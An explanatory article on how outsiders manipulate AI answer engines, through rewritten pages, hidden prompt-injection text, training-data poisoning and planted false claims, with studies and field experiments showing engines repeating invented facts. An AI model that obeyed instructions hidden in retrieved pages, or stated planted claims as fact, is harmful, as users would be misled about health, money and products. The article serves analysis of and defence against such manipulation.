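# Can AI answer engines keep their answers honest when outsiders try to manipulate them?

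## What is an answer engine, and what does it mean for its answers to keep their integrity?

An answer engine is a product in which a language model searches the web and writes a single answer to a question, usually with citations to some of the pages it read. Examples include ChatGPT's search feature, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Each combines a search engine, which finds pages, with a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. Search lets the model draw on pages that appeared after its training ended. It also gives anyone who can publish on the web a way to influence what the model reads, and companies, marketers and governments have reasons to try.

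OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Both counts include people who never ask for anything that needs a web search. The number of people using AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, is a closer measure of answer engine use. It had passed 1 billion a month by July, Google's chief executive, Pichai, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

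### From question to answer

Suppose a person with sore knees asks an answer engine, "Which joint supplement works best?" *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies of how web content gets into such answers, models the process from question to answer as a pipeline with an element of chance at every stage. Publishers can see the answer, but generally not which pages the engine considered or how it scored them.

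The engine first determines whether to search the web. A language model trained on a lot of text about glucosamine and turmeric can answer questions about them without searching. Schulte and colleagues (2026), whose audit Martinez reviews, ran a small set of Swiss queries on four engines over 45 days, and ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of its runs. Similarly, Google shows AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its ordinary results, for only some queries. Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked 55,393 trending queries and found a summary for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

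If the engine does search, it commonly rewrites the question into one or more search queries. The supplement question might become "joint supplement clinical trials", "glucosamine versus collagen knee pain" and "best joint supplements 2026". The wording matters because the first query leads towards medical pages and the last towards shopping guides. Neither the user nor the publishers choose this wording.

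The engine then fetches candidate pages, a step called retrieval. For the sore knees, these might include a summary of clinical trials, a hospital's advice page, two magazine rankings that earn commission on sales, a Reddit thread and several manufacturers' sites. The model cannot usefully read everything, so the engine scores the fetched pages again and passes only a few on. Engineers call this reranking. An exposure occurs when a page that somebody has written or altered to sway the answer gets through both steps and its text reaches the model.

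The model then writes the answer from the pages it was given and from what it learned in training, and the engine attaches citations. A citation is a link to a page, while a mention is the appearance of a name or claim in the answer, with or without a link. Martinez points out that an engine may cite a page without using it, paraphrase a page without linking to it, or take the whole structure of an answer from one source. A link also doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence beside it.

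### What a list of links leaves to the reader

A traditional search engine ranks pages and returns a list of links, leaving the person with sore knees to evaluate them. That person might open a few and notice that one belongs to a shop, another is ten years old, and two disagree. Many readers do this carelessly or not at all, but they can still see the sites' names side by side, and a dubious site has to compete with the others for their click.

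An answer engine compares sources for the reader and gives a single answer. It presents claims from a manufacturer's sales page and claims from a medical journal in the same even tone, so the reader has to open the citations to tell them apart. A seller also gains more from being named, because the answer may name only one or two products.

A page that has never ranked well in ordinary search can still reach readers through a generated answer. In an audit of 4,706 queries in the United States and Germany, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found that 53% of the domains cited by AI Overviews did not appear in Google's ordinary top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Google is also merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

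### Integrity and accuracy

An answer has integrity if it reflects the available evidence and not the efforts of an outsider who wants it changed. Integrity is different from accuracy, which means that what the answer states is true.

An engine can give an inaccurate answer without any outsider manipulating it. It may read a dose of 1,500 milligrams and write 150, or confuse two products with similar names. The available evidence may also be mistaken, as when an answer faithfully reports the best trials and a later trial overturns them.

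Conversely, an answer can lack integrity even when every statement in it is true. Suppose eight trials have tested a supplement, and two found less pain than with a placebo while six found no difference. The manufacturer commissions forty articles under different bylines, each accurately describing the two favourable trials. The engine retrieves several of them and writes that two placebo-controlled trials found a reduction in pain. That is true, and a reader who checks the citations will find it confirmed. But the manufacturer's articles have crowded out the other six trials, so the answer omits them and gives the reader a false picture of the evidence. Even a manipulated recommendation that happens to be right lacks integrity, because the same campaign would have produced the same recommendation for a useless product.

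Outsiders can try to influence an engine's answers without manipulating it. Researchers who publish a ninth trial may also hope to change what engines tell people, and a good engine should let them, because their trial adds evidence, while the forty articles only add pages. One way to draw the line is to ask whether a new page would rightly sway a careful reader who had all the pages and knew who wrote each one. If it would, it may rightly change the answer. This test leaves some cases unclear, such as when a company pays for a sound trial and then promotes the result far more heavily than its size justifies.

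A single answer can't show whether an engine has kept its integrity, because answers vary even when no one interferes. Schulte and colleagues compared the sources an engine used from one day to the next and found overlap scores of roughly 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no sources in common. Runs within the same day differed about as much. Kirsten and colleagues found that the pages AI Overviews cited for the same queries overlapped by only 18% across two months, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. If the sore-kneed user gets a different recommendation on Thursday than on Monday, chance alone could explain it. To show manipulation, an investigator needs repeated runs with and without the suspect material, or direct evidence of what the outsider did.

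### The parties and their points of entry

Users want a sound answer and mostly lack the time or knowledge to check it. The companies that run the engines want users to trust the answers, and they control every step from deciding to search to citing sources. Publishing platforms such as Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and news sites host much of what the engines read, and they set the rules for who may post. Many of these platforms carry user-generated content, meaning pages where ordinary people can add text.

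Other parties want to influence what the answer says. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for changing or publishing web content so that answer engines cite or repeat it more often. Much of this is ordinary editing. Competition pushes sellers towards it because an answer can name only a few products, so one product's gain is often another's loss. Covert manipulators want the same result but hide what they are doing. States may have political as well as commercial aims, and they can keep up a campaign even if it makes no money.

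Honest and covert optimisers work through the same channel, the text that the model reads, so the wish to be visible does not separate them. Martinez proposes four tests, all of which an honest change should pass:

- The facts on the page, and the qualifications attached to them, remain true.
- Any statistics, reviews and references are ones that a reader could verify.
- The page informs readers and contains no hidden commands to the model.
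- The page discloses its commercial purpose and does not invent faults in competitors.

A supplement maker who moves the dose and the trial results to the top of a product page passes all four tests, but one who writes fake customer reviews fails the test about verifiable evidence, even if the reviews are well written. The forty articles are a harder case. Each might pass on its own as a narrow but correct account of two trials, except that it doesn't disclose the client behind it. The damage comes from the articles' number and their hidden common origin, which neither a reader nor an engine can see on any one page.

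An outsider can act on the pipeline at four places. The easiest to reach is the text of a page the outsider already controls. Its wording affects whether the engine retrieves the page, how the page scores in reranking, and what the model takes from it.

Where a claim is published also matters. A claim on the manufacturer's own site looks like advertising, so the manufacturer may prefer to see it in a magazine ranking, a press release or a Reddit thread. Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that answer engines draw heavily on third-party coverage of brands, though Martinez cautions that the study had industry support and does not show that such coverage causes engines to recommend a brand. The choice of question matters too, because a few pages can dominate the results where little reliable material exists.

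An outsider can also hide instructions in a page or link, in text that the model treats as an order rather than as information. An example is an instruction to recommend a certain brand, written in white letters on a white background. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An instruction in a web page can affect how the model writes the answer only if the engine first fetches the page and passes that text to the model.

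Finally, an outsider can try training-data poisoning, which means publishing text in the hope that a company will collect it and that it will change what a model learns. Text that a model has learned from can affect its answers even when the engine runs no search. But poisoning is slow, because the outsider has to wait for a new model and usually cannot find out whether the text went into it. Getting a name into a model may not achieve much either, because a model can recognise a product and still rarely suggest it. Sharma (2026) tested 112 startups and found that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but brought them up in only 3.32% of the questions that asked for suggestions of that kind of product. These figures come from a single preprint on two models, which studied obscurity rather than poisoning.

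### The chance that an engine cites a page

Martinez splits the probability that an engine cites a given page into three factors:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

Suppose the engine runs a search 60% of the time when people ask the supplement question, 5% of those searches retrieve a particular seller's page, and the engine cites the page half the time it retrieves it. The engine then cites the page in 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.5% of its answers to that question, or 15 out of every 1,000.

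Many experiments measure only how likely an engine is to cite a page it has already retrieved. Researchers give the model a fixed set of pages, alter one of them and compare the answers. This design is clean, but a large gain in such a test can be a small gain overall. For example, if an engine retrieves a seller's page for 30 of every 1,000 answers and cites it half the time, the page is cited in 15. If a rewrite raises the chance of citation after retrieval from 50% to 70%, researchers would measure a relative improvement of 40%, but the page would be cited in only 6 more answers per 1,000. Even if the engine cited the page every time it retrieved it, the total would be only 30.

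The rewrite may also change the other factors. If the new wording matches the engine's search queries less well, and the chance of retrieval falls from 5% to 3%, the page ends up in about 13 answers in 1,000, fewer than before the rewrite. Kim and colleagues (2026) found losses of this kind when they tested rewritten pages in a system that included retrieval and reranking. Reranking comes after retrieval, so in the formula it is part of the chance of citation given retrieval, but an experiment that gives pages directly to the model skips it. In the survey, which covers studies up to July 2026, Martinez finds good evidence that a page can change an answer once the engine has retrieved it. None of the techniques in those studies had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page.

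The formula covers citations of one page. It does not cover mentions, which can occur without a search, and a manipulator can publish more than one page. If each of the forty articles has the same invented odds as the seller's page, each has a 2.5% chance of being cited once a search runs (0.05 × 0.5). If the articles succeed or fail independently, the chance that the engine cites at least one is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. Multiplying by the 60% chance that a search runs gives 38%, against 1.5% for a single page. Assuming independence favors the manipulator, since an engine may discard near-copies or retrieve the articles together. No number of articles could raise the figure above 60%, because the engine does not search the rest of the time.

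## How much can rewriting a web page change an answer?

Researchers test generative engine optimization by altering one page and comparing the answers. Their results differ widely, mostly because they include different amounts of the pipeline and define success differently.

### The founding experiment

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, named the practice and ran the first large test of it. They collected 10,000 questions, kept 1,000 for testing, and paired each with the text of Google's top five results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from those five pages and cited them. The researchers then chose one of the five at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and ran the question again. They tried nine kinds of rewrite, including simpler language, technical terms, an authoritative tone, extra keywords from the question, added statistics and added quotations.

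Each page's score was its share of the answer, measured by the proportion of words in sentences that cited it, with sentences near the top counting for more. The five pages' scores added up to 100, so an equal split would give each page 20. An unaltered page averaged 19.3. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2, adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and making the prose smoother raised it to 24.7. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7.

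The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%, and it is the main source of the claim that GEO can boost visibility "by up to 40%". The figure measures how much of an answer a page fills once the model has it, because the experiment began after the search and gave the model all five pages whatever their wording. Martinez notes that people often recast the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure how their rewrites affected search rankings, though they thought an effect unlikely. A drop in rankings could cancel the gain. The experiment also recorded no clicks or sales, so we can't tell from it whether filling more of an answer brings a page more readers.

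The group also tried 200 questions on Perplexity, a live product, but they uploaded the pages as files, so this test also skipped the search. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1 to 29.1. Adding references raised it to 26.8 but lowered the page's score from 24.7 to 19.0 on a second measure, for which GPT-3.5 rated qualities such as each source's relevance and influence.

Because the shares add up to 100, any gain for one page is a loss for the others. Adding quotations to one page raised its share by 7.9 points, and the combined share of the other four fell from 80.7 to 72.8. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the share of Google's fifth result rose by 115% and that of its first result fell by 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this as a chance for small publishers who struggle to rank, but it equally helps a page that ranks fifth because it is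 worse.

Martinez points out that the rewriting procedure did not strongly require the statistics and references it added to be true. In one published example, a page about Swiss chocolate more than doubled its visibility after the rewrite credited a consumption figure to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group".

### A wider test, with rivals

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on a broader set of tasks, with more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents in six domains. The model had to recommend items in three domains (retail products, video games and books) and answer questions in the other three (web questions, news and debates). The benchmark measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite.

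Only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain showed a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three were in product recommendation. The best result came from putting a short summary at the top of retail listings, which moved them up by an average of 0.36 of a place. Of those listings, 61% did not move, 26.2% rose and 12.8% fell. Adding statistics, the second-best method in the founding experiment, moved debate pages down by 0.8 of a place.

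Puerto and colleagues then changed only the order in which the model received the documents. Moving a retail listing to the top raised its citation by 2.77 places, nearly eight times the effect of the best rewrite. Traditional search engine optimization competes for this kind of position, so they concluded that it still matters more than rewriting for the model.

These results conflict less with the founding experiment than they seem to, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited first. Puerto and colleagues also argue that the older study's position-weighted scores support them, but this seems inconsistent with the study's published table, in which those scores rose for eight of the nine rewrites. Citation order is probably the better measure for a question about joint supplements, since the seller mostly wants its product named first, but the share of the answer's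 words that a page supplies may matter more for a question about a war or a drug's side effects.

They also varied how many of ten competing pages adopted the same rewrite. The average gain per adopter shrank as more pages adopted it and approached zero when all ten had, because ten pages cannot all move up a ranking of ten. A rewrite that everyone uses therefore has little effect on the order of recommendations, and the answer is most distorted when one seller has a method that the others lack.

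### Which features of a page matter

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tried to isolate the features that lead a model to cite one page over another. They gave a model two versions of a product review that differed in a single feature, and recorded which version the answer cited first. They replaced real brands with invented ones so that fame would not affect the result, and they showed each pair in both orders, except when order was the feature under test. They ran 252,000 trials across 18 features and six models.

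They reported the results as odds, where 5 to 1 means that a version wins about 83% of the time. Relevance and position had the largest effects. A review on the right topic beat one on the wrong topic by at least 221 to 1 in every model, and the first review in the list beat the second by at least 1,795 to 1. These numbers are extreme because of the study's design. The irrelevant reviews discussed different products, and about 86% of answers contained only one link, so a slight preference could decide which review won.

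The smaller effects say more about what a publisher could change:

| Feature of the winning version | Lowest odds in any model | Highest odds in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Dated 2026 instead of 2019 | 14 to 1 | over 10,000 to 1 |
| States a price | 6 to 1 | over 10,000 to 1 |
| Confident instead of hedged wording | 3 to 1 | 754 to 1 |
| Supports its claims with evidence | 2 to 1 | over 10,000 to 1 |
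| Organised into sections instead of dense paragraphs | 0.8 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

The effects vary so much across models that their direction is more informative than their size. (According to the paper's text, the effects of date and price are above 100 to 1 in all six models, but its table contradicts this.) Formatting hardly mattered. The result for dates is a problem for answer integrity because the two reviews contained the same facts and anyone can change a date. The result for hedging could be worse, since an honest page about a supplement with mixed trial results has to hedge. But the experiment's hedged text was close to parody, with a vacuum cleaner that "might possibly deliver cleaning", and a page with measured caution may not lose as badly.

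All three researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells marketing software, and the study ends with a checklist for marketers. GPT-4o wrote the paired reviews, and the researchers inspected about a fifth of them. The researchers never ran a search, and a real engine would give the model more than two pages.

Records from live engines avoid that artificiality but make it hard to establish cause. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) uses about 2.1 million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, AI Overviews and Gemini, collected over six months. It includes only pages that the engines cited. A page with many statistics may also have a better-known publisher or a higher search ranking, and citation records cannot show whether the engines would have cited the page as often without the statistics.

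### Rewrites learned from the engine

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, which finds rules for rewriting web pages automatically instead of relying on somebody's guess about what a model will use, such as "add quotations". For each question, AutoGEO compares the page that gained the most visibility in an answer with the page that gained the least. A language model explains the difference and condenses the explanation into a short observation. After thousands of questions, AutoGEO merges these observations into general rules and discards the vague ones. A model can then rewrite any page to follow the rules.

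The group also trained a small model to rewrite pages at less than 1% of the cost. During training, they rewarded it for making the page more visible, following the rules and preserving the original meaning. The systems improved visibility by 36% on average, using the founding experiment's measures, without making the answers worse. The best rules differed between engines and between subjects, so a publisher has to keep learning new ones to keep the advantage. As in the founding experiment, the model received five pages with each question, and rewriting a page didn't affect whether it was included.

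Newer optimisers automate more of the work. *AgenticGEO* (2026) describes an agent that evolves its own rewriting strategies. Its instructions for adding references and quotations forbid inventing them, but a dishonest user could delete that line.

### What happens when the page has to be found again

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put retrieval and reranking back into the test in *SAGEO Arena*. They built a small answer engine over 171,003 web pages and gave it 2,700 questions. For each question, a keyword retriever fetched 100 passages, a reranker passed the top ten to the model, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answer. The researchers then picked one page at random from those that had reached the model, rewrote it without reference to the question, returned it to the collection and ran the search again.

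The table shows how often the page was still present at each step. Unaltered pages score 100% in the third column because the researchers chose only pages that had reached that step. They score lower in the second column because the reranker can promote a passage from well below the top 20.

| Version of the page | In the top 20 after retrieval | In the ten passed to the model | Cited in the answer |
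|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text rewritten, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Quotations added to the main text | 57% | 90% | 47% |
| Main text rewritten by AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Only titles, headings and other labels rewritten, average of ten methods | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Text and labels rewritten to suit each step | 75% | 80% | 58% |

None of the ten methods raised the citation rate when it changed only the main text, largely because of the words the rewrites used. A keyword retriever scores a page by the words it shares with the query, and some rewrites replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" with "somnolence", which few people search for. AutoGEO made pages much longer, which diluted the words that did match. The reranker then ranked pages lower when new material strayed from the question or pushed the answer further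 down the page. The model saw only the top ten pages, and in 5.8% of cases the page slipped from tenth to eleventh.

The gain that Wu and colleagues measured may also show up in these figures. The model received AutoGEO's pages for only 58% of questions and cited them for 39%, so it cited about two-thirds of the ones it received, compared with half of the unaltered pages. Some of that difference may be due to selection, since the pages that still reached the model after the rewrite were probably the most relevant to begin with. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the rewrite made pages less likely to reach the model but more likely to be cited when they did. A 36% gain in visibility is lost if a page reaches the model about 26% less often, and in this test AutoGEO's pages reached it 42% less often.

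The losses on the live web may well be smaller. Every page in the test already stood in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but could not bring one in. The keyword retriever also penalized rewrites unusually heavily. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with one that compares meanings, AutoGEO's loss at retrieval shrank from 36% to 2%. Outsiders generally cannot tell how a commercial engine combines the two kinds of retrieval. But the losses later in the pipeline were not limited to one model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the average rewrite cut the citation rate from 77% to 68%.

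Rewriting the labels worked better at retrieval. These include the title, the headings and the descriptions that search engines read but visitors may never see. One rewrite changed the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" to "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which makes the page's topic clear to both a retriever and a person. The best method combined such labels with a main text that opened with its central claim, and left passages alone if they were already clear. For pages that were already doing well, it raised citations from 50 to 58 per 100 questions. In shopping, where sellers have the most reason to rewrite their pages, each individual rewriting method made citation less likely.

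### The honest publisher and the manipulator

Based on these findings, an honest publisher should use the words its readers search with, name the page's subject in the title, answer the question near the top, and give the price and the real date. It should also support its claims with evidence and leave out padding. Most of these changes help human readers too. The publisher should expect a modest gain, but it should also expect to lose part of that gain as competitors make the same changes.

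A manipulator can make all of these changes and can also deceive in ways an honest publisher cannot, such as inventing an expert's quote, putting this year's date on an old review, or leaving out the six trials in which the supplement failed. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) found, in line with earlier work, that text closely matching the user's query is the most persuasive to a model. If people ask for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a shop that claims to sell exactly that is likely to be recommended, even if the claim is false. Relevance is among the factors with the strongest evidence behind them, and a seller can partly fake it by repeating the words of the question.

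Existing spam filters offer only partial protection. Chen, Hong and colleagues examined what happens to traditional search spam in engines that use language models (*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, 2026). According to a summary by Li, Shao and colleagues (*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, 2026), the search side of these engines filtered out the older tricks, but text aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked. A page rewritten to suit a model can be fluent, relevant and free of false statements, so a spam filter has little to detect.

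Li and colleagues also tested seven GEO methods against five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With no special defence in the engine, the methods succeeded 50.3% of the time on average. The models would have used the original pages some of the time too, so this figure doesn't measure how much the rewriting added. It does show that newer models still rely on pages written to suit them.

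The experiments may also understate what a determined manipulator can do. Kim and colleagues rewrote each page without reference to the question, and the page then competed with others that already answered it well. A manipulator can instead choose the question first, ideally one that few others have written about, and write a new page for it.

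## What happens when someone publishes a false claim for answer engines to find?

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs eaten at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had let him use their names. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google repeated it nearly word for word in both its Gemini app and AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though one test can't show whether Claude rejected the page or had not yet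 found it.

Germain's site gets little traffic, and he used no technical tricks. The article probably succeeded because nothing else on the web answered the question. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Germain filled a second void with an article about made-up traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. His interviewer at Scientific American searched for them on Google during the recording, and the AI Overview presented two of the officers as real.

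The hot dog answers didn't last. When Gizmodo checked later, AI Overviews showed an answer that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking, and when pressed for real information it linked to Germain's article and labeled it misleading or humorous. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked herself first, but the engine still named Germain. He suspects that his claim appeared on more pages by then, because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC said it was false. If he is right, exposing a planted claim can give engines more copies of it to find.

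### Claims that people act on

Germain also found companies influencing answers about health and money. Gizmodo reports that one engine falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold IRAs (American retirement accounts that hold gold) came straight from press releases promoting the companies they recommended. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance when it returned to the subject in May, and that Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate generated answers.

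A press release can also gain credibility from the sites that reprint it. Phan Nay (2026), in *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots*, describes an author who paid about $80 for a release that called a new book on search optimization "bestselling". Hundreds of sites republished the release, including those of the Associated Press and the Globe and Mail. When a consultant searched Google for bestselling books on the subject, AI Overviews recommended the book and cited the reprints.

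The engines clearly drew on promotional pages for these answers, but it is harder to say how much difference those pages made, because nobody knows what the engines would have recommended without them.

Invented research has also led engines to give false answers. The scientist Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease, "bixonimania", and described it in two papers on a preprint server, a site that hosts research before other scientists have reviewed it. Microsoft's Copilot was already describing the disease in April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Futurism reports that Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity presented it as real, although the papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* to signal that they were fake. In answers to the journal *Nature*, ChatGPT first described the disease as probably made up, then a few days later as real. Because answers can change like this, Claude's one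 good answer about hot dogs is weak evidence that it would resist the same claim on another day.

### Which sites the engines cite, and who can post on them

Each of these tests involved one or two claims and a handful of answers. The best evidence of how often such attempts succeed is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a field study that Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China ran on the live web.

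They first looked at which sites the engines use, by putting 120 questions about products, technical matters, news and opinions to ten engines in March 2026. Four mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and one labelled "Google AI". The other six, Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao, mainly serve the Chinese-language web. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* notes that the paper doesn't specify which Google product "Google AI" was.

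The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. A small group of sites received many of them. The 20 sites that DeepSeek cited most received 20.5% of its citations, while Wenxin's top 20 received 70.8%. The top-20 lists also differed between engines, with an average overlap score of 0.20 out of 1 for any two engines. Someone who places a claim where one engine will find it may therefore miss most of the others.

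For each engine, between six and ten of its ten most-cited sites let ordinary people post. Ordinary people didn't necessarily write the cited pages, since a link to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's channel. To test how open the sites were, the researchers tried to register three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless test posts from each account. On 15 platforms, registering and posting were easy or only moderately hard. On 18, any review of a new post took minutes or caused no visible delay. Reddit, the site that Grok and Google AI cited most, was one of the harder platforms because it requires new users to earn approval from others and is strict about deleting posts.

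An answer engine's owner decides which sites to cite, but a different company decides who may publish on them. Liu and colleagues call the result a "citation–governance gap". A platform may approve a post that is harmless by its own rules, and an engine may then present it to users as evidence.

### Three planted topics

In April the group picked the site each engine cited most among those that would accept their posts. Some engines had the same top site, so there were nine sites. The group published 27 articles, one on each of three topics per site. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", the real dispute over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard.

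The articles contained made-up names and figures, such as a 94.7% reduction in fuel-tank cavitation, which the researchers could recognise if an engine repeated them. Before publishing, they checked that the engines gave no substantive information about the invented topics and did not already use the made-up details. Afterwards, they asked every engine five questions per topic each day for a week. Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a made-up detail.

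Eight of the ten engines cited the invented concept within seven days. DeepSeek cited none of the articles, and Qwen cited only those on the other two topics.

Liu and colleagues also calculated citation rates starting from the day an engine first cited an article on a topic. These are much higher than the overall rates. Yuanbao, for example, apparently first cited an article about the invented concept on the seventh day, when all five of its answers linked to one. Its rate from that day is 100%, but over the whole week it cited the articles in about 5 of 35 answers, or 14%.

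Across the three topics, engines cited the articles in 176 answers. That is 17.5% of all answers, but 47% of the 375 answers given from the day an engine first cited the articles on that topic. The second rate is higher because it excludes the days before an engine first cited the articles, as well as engines that never cited them on that topic. By definition, it also starts on a day with at least one citation. The overall rate is the better guide to what users saw that week, while the rate after first citation shows how regularly an engine used the articles once it had started.

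The last column of the table estimates the overall rate for each topic, assuming that the 1,004 answers were spread evenly across the three.

| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Cited, after first citation | Repeated a made-up detail, after first citation | Cited, whole week (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) | 39% |
| Opinion on a real dispute | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) | 5% |
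| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) | 9% |

Over the whole week, engines cited the articles on the invented concept about eight times as often as the opinion articles on the real dispute. The rates after first citation understate this difference because they leave out the seven engines that never cited the opinion articles.

Answers often included a citation without the claim. Perplexity cited the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated a made-up detail, while Doubao repeated one in 23 of 35. A mention also doesn't mean that the engine presented the claim as true, because the researchers didn't score whether an answer was credulous or sceptical. ChatGPT's later reply about Germain linked to his article and dismissed it, but by their method it would have counted as a citation and probably as a mention too.

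### Inventions and crowded questions

The group then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a photography project. They published only three posts per topic, on the three sites that had worked best, and asked three questions a day for a week. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or made-up detail. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a made-up detail. These overall rates are comparable to the first test's 17.5% and 7.5%, not its 63%. But the first test also included an opinion on a real dispute, while the second used only invented topics. The first test's two invented topics had a combined citation rate of about 24%, so the second test's rate was somewhat higher, with a third as many posts per topic.

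Engines cited the photography project in 58% of answers and the snack shop in 51%. The three lowest rates were all for consumer goods: 23% for a toy, 22% for a smart-home device and 0% for a scented storage box, whose name the engines seem to have misread. DeepSeek again cited nothing. Questions about goods may bring up pages about real competing products, which would help to explain both these low rates and the weak result for the keyboard. Neither test isolated this effect, because the topic, the amount of competing material and the kind of question all changed together.

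An earlier experiment drew an objection that applies here too. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025), Makosiewicz, an employee of the search-marketing company Ahrefs, invented a maker of luxury paperweights and spread three false stories about it. Over two months, almost every engine used some of the false material. Perplexity and Grok repeated invented founders, cities and sales figures, according to PPC Land. Makosiewicz concluded that the most detailed story wins even if it is false. A critique in Search Engine Journal replied that the engines were not choosing between truth and lies, since an invented company has no true history.

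The same is true of the Cactus Gravity Protocol, for which the planted articles were the only evidence. An engine could keep its integrity by reporting the articles and adding that it found no independent confirmation, but would lose it by stating their contents as established fact. Counts of citations and mentions don't distinguish between these two kinds of answer.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that a publisher can reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. In the keyboard case, which comes closest to what a seller of joint supplements would want, only three engines cited the articles, and only 4 of 85 answers after first citation repeated a made-up detail. The researchers think that crowded markets may require more posts, older accounts or paid engagement. A real seller could use these methods, but the researchers did not test them. For ethical reasons they also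 avoided health, finance and politics, so their success rates don't cover the subjects where a false answer could do the most harm.

### After the posts came down

The researchers left the 27 articles online for eleven days, deleted them all, and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao cited the deleted articles on the invented concept throughout those four days, and several other engines did so occasionally. The engines immediately stopped citing the opinion articles. Qwen stopped citing the keyboard articles, but Yuanbao and Doubao cited them after the deletion.

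Part of the explanation may be that engines keep copies of pages. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues placed unique codes on test pages and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another. After a page changes, their answers can reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. The researchers did not test Doubao, and four days is a long time for a stored copy of this kind. An out-of-date search index could also keep a deleted page in an engine's results, and nobody outside the company can tell which was responsible.

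The delay hurts honest publishers too, since a correction may take as long to reach an answer as a deletion. It also keeps users from checking sources, because anyone who followed Doubao's citation to a deleted article could not have seen who wrote it or how little evidence supported it.

### One article and forty posts

To compare publishing sites directly, the Fudan group also wrote a matched pair of articles about each of five real but little-known travel destinations. They published one article in each pair on a site that the engines cited often and the other on a site that they cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer. The researchers then had to add more posts to the other sites to get any of them into an answer. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts. The least successful was a WordPress blog that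 the researchers hosted themselves, where no engine cited any of their 40 posts within a week.

Publishing more articles on a favoured site increased citations, but less than proportionately. The researchers published between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented technologies on Sohu, a large Chinese site. The topic with one article received 24 citations across the ten engines, and the topic with 20 received 128, about five times as many. If each article had succeeded independently, as in the earlier calculation about the supplement maker's forty articles, the second total should have been closer to 20 times the first. This comparison is rough because each number of articles went with a different topic and publication date.

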